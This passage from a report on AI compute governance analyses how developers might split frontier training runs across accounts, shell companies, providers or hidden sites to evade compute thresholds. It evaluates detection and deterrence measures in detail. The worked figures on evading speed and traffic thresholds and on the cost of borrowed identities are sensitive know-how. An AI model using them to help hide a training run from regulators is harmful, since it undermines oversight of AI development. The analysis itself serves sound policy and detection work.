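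The arrangement appears to have been legal, because the export rules covered shipments of chips and not remote use. It involved no splitting, since INF Tech had no quantity limit to stay under. But it shows that companies will get large amounts of compute through intermediaries when a rule stops them from getting it directly. If a future law limited how much compute each foreign customer could rent, similar intermediaries could divide the capacity among several customers.

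### Why split training runs might stay invisible

None of these cases involves a developer who divided a training run to stay under an AI threshold. A lack of public examples would be weak evidence that nobody has done so. The laws are recent, and the ones in force count compute by model, so splitting a run doesn't remove the developer's duty. A developer who wanted to avoid the European or Californian rules could use one large cluster and report a lower figure. If discovered, this would look like false reporting rather than splitting.

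The American cluster rule gave developers more reason to split, since chips in separate data centres counted separately. But the order that contained it lasted less than 15 months, and companies already had other reasons to use several sites, such as a shortage of electricity. An outsider who knew that a company had trained a model in two data centres would not know whether the reporting rule had influenced that choice.

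An absence of known cases would be stronger evidence that developers aren't splitting runs if split runs were likely to become public. If ten developers had each split one run, and each had a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that no case would be known is about 60%. With a 50% chance of exposure, it would be about 0.1%. The current chance of exposure is probably closer to 5% than to 50%, because developers measure their own compute and no regulator routinely compares usage across cloud companies.

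The cloud providers best placed to notice a split training run also have little reason to look for one, because a developer who pays every bill is a good customer to each of them. Companies do investigate accounts that hurt their business. Anthropic searched for fraudulent accounts because it believed that competitors were copying its product, and cloud companies investigate free accounts that mine cryptocurrency because they lose money on them.

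## Detecting split runs and raising the cost of splitting

Cloud providers have little reason to look for split training runs, but a law could require them to. Heim and colleagues want governments to use providers as intermediaries, much as governments already require airlines to check passengers' identities and banks to keep records of payments. Providers would secure their data centres, record who uses how much compute, check what developers tell the regulator and cut off customers who break the rules. Seferis and Fist designed two algorithms for the checking, which aim to catch compute structuring, the splitting or disguising of workloads to avoid regulation. They ran no experiment and rely on assumptions about what providers can see, so the best way to judge their method is to work through it with numbers.

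### Two algorithms for cloud providers

Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can record each workload's chips, running time, network traffic and energy use without seeing the customer's code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are and which workloads each of them runs.
- Providers can report large workloads to one another or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names.
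- Developers want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. Anyone who needs three years or more is no longer a concern, because the frontier will have moved on.

The assumption about usage records has the best support. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect these records to improve their services. Providers currently share reports only to a limited extent.

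One algorithm sorts workloads and the other adds them up. If a customer declares that a workload is training, the sorting algorithm accepts this. Otherwise it compares three quantities with thresholds:

- C, the total number of operations, estimated from the chips and the time booked
- R, the speed in operations per second
- B, the bandwidth between servers inside the cluster.

A workload that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, one that reaches one or two as potentially training, and one that reaches none as not training. If the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 for this step, so that the algorithm also detects parts as small as a hundredth of the legal threshold. They think customers would find the algorithm hard to evade, because running extra tasks to make training look like, for example, a weather simulation would add operations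 without reducing the number the training itself needs.

The adding algorithm takes a customer's identifier and a list of that customer's workloads, including any booked for later. For each time interval, it collects the workloads that might be training and adds up those that follow one another. It also adds up workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, D. It then combines the two kinds of total. If any total reaches the legal threshold for operations or the speed threshold R, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection.

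In the earlier example, a developer runs 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in sequence on four accounts. Suppose all four are in its own name. Each account records 8.75 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the legal threshold but far above 10^24. The first two total 1.75 × 10^26 FLOP, so the algorithm flags the developer by the time it books the second account.

### Testing the speed threshold

Seferis and Fist want R to be low enough that nobody can train a frontier model in less than three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP and a limit of three years,

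R = 10^26 / (3 × 3.156 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

This is the peak speed of about 1,070 H100s. The developer in the example would need 100,000 H100s to finish in 102 days, or 93 times as many. Its first account would therefore exceed R regardless of who owned the other three.

Sequential splitting, the cheapest kind, doesn't evade this test, because each part has to run fast for the whole run to finish soon. A developer who wanted to complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 29,300 H100s at 40% utilisation. To stay below R, it would have to divide the run into at least 28 parallel parts under different names. If the parts were at distant sites, the efficiency losses that Epoch AI infers from published experiments would raise the number of parts to about 60.

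The drawback is false alarms, because many companies that will never train a frontier model can afford 1,070 H100s, which cost about $19 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The speed test also ignores how long the chips run. A customer who rented 1,100 H100s for one day could perform at most 9.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the legal threshold, and would still face inspection. For the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, R would correspond to about 107 H100s, which cost less than $2 million a year. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms partly because few companies can finance a frontier run, but far more can pay for enough chips to set off the alarm.

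Regulators could relax the threshold somewhat, because no customer reaches peak speed in practice. At 40% utilisation, 1,070 H100s would need seven and a half years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold of about 2,670 chips would still meet the three-year target. The higher threshold would leave less margin for customers with unusually high utilisation.

The provider then has to find out what the flagged customers are doing. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads. They warn that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. If a provider checked 1,000 large workloads and ten of them were frontier training runs, it would wrongly accuse about 50 customers and correctly identify nine or ten. Researchers also produced most of the data on a few kinds of hardware. According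 to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to evade it.

The sorting step also leaves out of the totals any workload that stays below all three thresholds, however many such workloads the customer runs. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that detection would become harder if developers could train with many small parts. A provider can avoid this problem by adding up all the compute a customer rents. As Heim and colleagues point out, that total is an upper limit on any single run, whatever the workloads were. The provider would then need to classify workloads only to clear customers with high totals.

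### One customer or many names

The adding algorithm starts from a customer identifier, so it depends on the Sybil problem already being solved. If 28 shell companies each rent one part of a run, the provider applies the algorithm 28 times and finds 28 medium-sized customers.

For parallel workloads, the provider could do without the identifier. It could find clusters that exchange a lot of data and add up their compute, regardless of who rents them. This would also reveal independent companies that pool their compute. The method doesn't work for sequential workloads, because nearly every workload a provider runs follows some other workload, whether or not the two are related. The only link between the parts of a sequential run may be a single transfer of the model's weights.

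The speed threshold already makes sequential runs either conspicuous or very slow. The main gap is parallel splitting under many names. To detect it, the method relies on access to the data that the parts exchange.

### How visible is the traffic?

Seferis and Fist suggest calculating D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of training steps, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, one full exchange at 32 bits per number is about 2.7 terabytes, or about 630,000 terabytes over 235,000 steps. Lowering that by a factor of 1,000 would give a D of about 630 terabytes.

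That value of D would no longer be low enough, because the participants in Covenant-72B cut their traffic about 4,400-fold, which in this example would leave 143 terabytes. Lowering D by another factor of ten, to 63 terabytes, would catch such a run. But at four bytes per token, a text dataset of 15 trillion tokens is about that large, so a customer who only copied training data between two clusters might also exceed D.

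When Seferis and Fist wrote their paper, the low-communication experiments they knew of had used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. They doubted the methods would work at the frontier, and Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument without settling it. They also argued that a training run normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so any regular exchange would look suspicious. They concede only that this kind of detection would fail if the parts of a run hardly needed to communicate, for example if developers could train separate sections of a model independently and combine them at the end.

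Rahman is much more pessimistic and rates internet traffic monitoring as very weak against both companies and states. Training traffic is encrypted, can be as low in volume as an ordinary household's, and need not follow a recognisable pattern.

Seferis and Fist disagree with Rahman partly because they consider different observers. Seferis and Fist consider a cloud provider that knows which of its machines contain AI chips and can measure the traffic entering and leaving them. Rahman considers internet companies that carry encrypted traffic for millions of customers, and developers who own their chips. Traffic records are therefore more promising for rented clusters than for private sites. Even in the cloud, if a run is split across providers, each provider sees only its own end of the traffic between them.

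### Sharing records between providers

The proposed remedy is for providers to share records. Seferis and Fist think this would be technically easy because there are so few large providers and they already collect the data. Heim and colleagues add that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting across providers impractical. If the threshold is slightly above the compute of current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough capacity and go unnoticed by all of them.

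This argument assumes that better models need far more compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP per training run, and in many cases far less. These models included some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A developer as efficient as Anthropic could stay below 10^26 FLOP without splitting a run, and one that needed slightly more compute would need only two providers.

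Perhaps fewer than ten providers can host a whole frontier run, but more may be able to host part of one. A tenth of a 100-day run at 10^26 FLOP takes only about 2,900 H100s, and the Jakarta data centre used by INF Tech has chips equivalent to roughly 5,300 H100s. A system for sharing records would have to include companies of that size, many of which operate outside the United States and Europe.

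Sharing also has drawbacks for customers. Details of a training run are commercially sensitive, and competition law may limit what rival providers can tell each other about their customers. Seferis and Fist would use identifiers in place of legal names. But the identifiers are useful only if a customer has the same one at every provider, so somebody would still need to know who controls each company. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects honest customers better, but a provider that sees only a tenth of a run might have no such grounds.

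Sharing records across borders is harder still. European judges have twice struck down agreements allowing companies to transfer personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes over compute records. Governments might also misuse the information. China's intelligence law obliges companies to help the state, and in 2022 the United States used surveillance orders to obtain data from more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Customers who distrust the system could move to countries that do not take part.

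As a compromise, Heim and colleagues propose that providers report to the government of the customer's own country, which would exchange some information with its partners. This might work between allies, but it would do little to deter a developer whose own government wanted the run to succeed.

None of these records covers developers who own their data centres. There, the provider and the customer are the same company, or close partners that share an interest in hiding a run. Heim and colleagues recommend whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for these cases.

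### Making extra identities expensive

Other measures are meant to make splitting less worthwhile. The table shows which of the four properties in Maleki and colleagues' theorem each measure weakens for AI chips. The readiness ratings for cloud records, identity checks, registers, location checks, licences and inspections follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Measure | Property it weakens | Readiness |
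|---|---|---|
| Verified customers and beneficial owners | Divisibility, since each extra name has a cost | Needs some engineering |
| Totals across providers | None; it changes what the regulator counts | Billing records exist, but providers do not combine them |
| Chip register | Transferability, since transfers leave a record | Needs some engineering |
| Location checks | Transferability between places | Software version needs some engineering |
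| Time-limited chip licences | Reusability | Needs research and new chips |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Additivity between small sites | Needs only a change in the rules |
| Whistleblower rewards | None; they make coordination riskier | Need only a change in the rules |
| Inspections | None; they raise the chance of detection | Usable now |

Identity checks make it more expensive to divide capacity among many names. But if each check costs the same, one owner with four shell companies pays no more than four separate owners. Checks create a Sybil cost, as Kwon and colleagues use the term, only when they reveal that the four companies have one owner. Heim and colleagues think providers could afford thorough checks because so few customers rent frontier-scale clusters. They point to banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients. The American proposal to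 require identity checks for foreign customers has not become law.

Adding up compute across providers removes the benefit of splitting because the duty then depends on the total, even though the chips remain as divisible and reusable as before. The principle that protocol rules cannot make up for the wrong kind of resource therefore does not carry over here. Maleki and colleagues proved it for networks where nobody controls admission or knows who the participants are.

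A chip register would help with developers who own their hardware. Rahman considers it especially effective against scattered training, which needs more chips than a central run to produce the same model. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes registration easier. But *The Closing Window* warns that smuggled chips may leave no records and that states might stockpile hardware before a ban takes effect. Developers can also combine registered chips with older, unrecorded ones.

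To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal travels both ways and cannot go faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Rahman expects location checks to let authorities find hidden sites. That seems optimistic for this method alone, since it can show that a chip has left a country but probably not which building it is in.

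Time-limited licences would require owners to renew each chip's permission to run. In one design, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. If each renewal had a fee, the cost of keeping chips would grow in proportion to time, as Maleki and colleagues want. But 1,000 chips would need 1,000 renewals whether they had one owner or fifty, so the fee would not discourage splitting. Licences would be useful mainly because an authority could refuse to renew them. Developing the necessary chips could take up to four years, and deploying enough of them another four. Many governments would also object to a foreign authority that could switch off their computers.

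A related proposal would let chips communicate quickly only within an approved group. Rahman writes that this would block the exchanges that low-communication training needs, but whether it would depends on the speed allowed outside the group. One version would allow up to 1 gigabyte per second, 80 times the speed of the 100-megabit-per-second connections in Rahman's simulation.

### The memory limit

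Existing and proposed cluster rules count only computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a relatively slow cluster of them can hold a large model. A site with 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips is slightly slower than one with 16 H100s but has 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. Rahman therefore recommends that the draft treaty also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

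This would cut the largest model that an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient or divide a larger one between sites, and either way the small sites together would achieve less than a single cluster with the same chips.

Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a hidden run at 10^25 FLOP by about 50%, from $31 million to $46 million, which is not much of an obstacle for a large company. The effect on quality is greater, because an equally good model would need about five times as many sites. If that ratio applied to the 34 sites in the simulation, the developer would need 170 sites, and the hardware would cost about $137 million at Rahman's prices.

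Rahman expects little burden on other users because ordinary servers have far less memory, and gives 640 gigabytes as typical. That figure is too low for the newest hardware, such as Nvidia's GB200 systems, in which eight chips have a total of 1,536 gigabytes. The rule would therefore cover a single eight-chip server, but the treaty's speed limit would already cover it because its chips are equivalent to about 18 H100s.

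### Informants and inspectors

Running many sites takes more people than running one, and any of them could report the operation. Rahman recommends a reward scheme modelled on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would create similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export controls.

A reward tied to the penalty is attractive only if the penalty is large. California's maximum fine of $1 million would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which might not be enough for a well-paid engineer to risk a career. A European fine of $300 million would yield $30 million to $90 million. Raising fines would therefore both deter developers and improve the chance of catching them. Rahman expects rewards to work well against companies but poorly against states, because a foreign programme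 would struggle to reach or protect state employees.

Arms control offers a precedent for inspections: the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Even random inspections are more likely to catch a developer with many hidden sites than a developer with one. If inspectors chose 100 of 10,000 possible buildings each year, they would have a 1% chance of visiting any particular building but about a 29% chance of finding at least one of 34 hidden sites. A single large cluster would, however, attract attention in other ways, such as through its electricity use.

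Finding one site doesn't stop a run that can continue without it, so Rahman advises inspectors to visit all suspected sites at the same time. Inspectors would also have to overcome the deniability that small sites offer.

### Markets in borrowed identities

Limits attached only to account names fail, so Maleki and colleagues would tie each limit to something its owner cannot transfer, such as a particular device. But their model leaves out identity markets, and the resale of access to Claude in China shows that such markets can supply thousands of accounts.

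If a developer can pay someone else to pass the checks, an extra account costs as much as a borrowed identity. Suppose a credible front company costs $1 million. Four would cost $4 million, more than the $1.5 million that a developer might save by avoiding a reporting duty. But even 28 would cost only $28 million, less than 2% of the $1.5 billion at stake under the cap in the earlier example. Identity checks could therefore discourage developers from splitting runs to avoid paperwork, but they would deter few from doing so to evade a prohibition.

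The speed threshold forces a developer to use many small parts, but a front company can rent a small part more easily without raising suspicion. A quarter of the $500 million run would require a $125 million contract, which few unknown companies could sign. A small part, such as 1,070 H100s for 100 days, costs only about $5 million to rent.

Borrowed names don't get around rules about the hardware itself. A memory limit, a chip licence or a location check applies no matter who signed the contract, although a register that lists only nominal owners would be misleading. Each person who lends a name could also claim a reward for reporting the scheme. If the lender earned $50,000 for the use of a company, the smallest reward from a $1 million fine would be $100,000, twice as much.

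Real companies that pool their compute don't need borrowed identities, so a regulator would have to notice the data they exchange or hear about the project from a member.

### Measuring the model instead

Regulators could also measure what the training produced instead of counting compute. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower number means better predictions.

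Under this proposal, developers would agree not to go below a given perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar plan from OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want safeguards in place before each step up. Both plans would be voluntary commitments, not laws.

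Splitting a run among accounts does not help a developer under such a limit, because the finished model has the same perplexity whoever paid for the chips. If the split wastes compute, the model scores worse. Perplexity also avoids the problems of distillation and of later training by an independent company, since it doesn't depend on how the model was made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute alone as a measure because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

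Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was more doubtful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called perplexity an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only the raw model, before reinforcement learning, when models learn to write code or solve scientific problems. A developer held back by a perplexity limit could therefore still make its models more capable by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

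Developers could also game such a limit, because they would benefit from a bad score. A test can show that a model predicts text at least as well as its score, but not that the developer has no better model. Compute caps have the same weakness. A regulator would also need access to the raw model inside the company, because developers rarely release it.

Outsiders can't test a model they don't know about. If a developer trains one in secret and uses it only internally, chip purchases, rental records and employees might still reveal the training run. Compute also gives earlier warning, because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

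If the developer does release the model, its abilities might suggest that training took more compute than the developer admitted, but this would be weak evidence of a hidden run. McCandlish made his disclosure because people tended to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and an investigator who relied on similar estimates could easily suspect an efficient developer of splitting.
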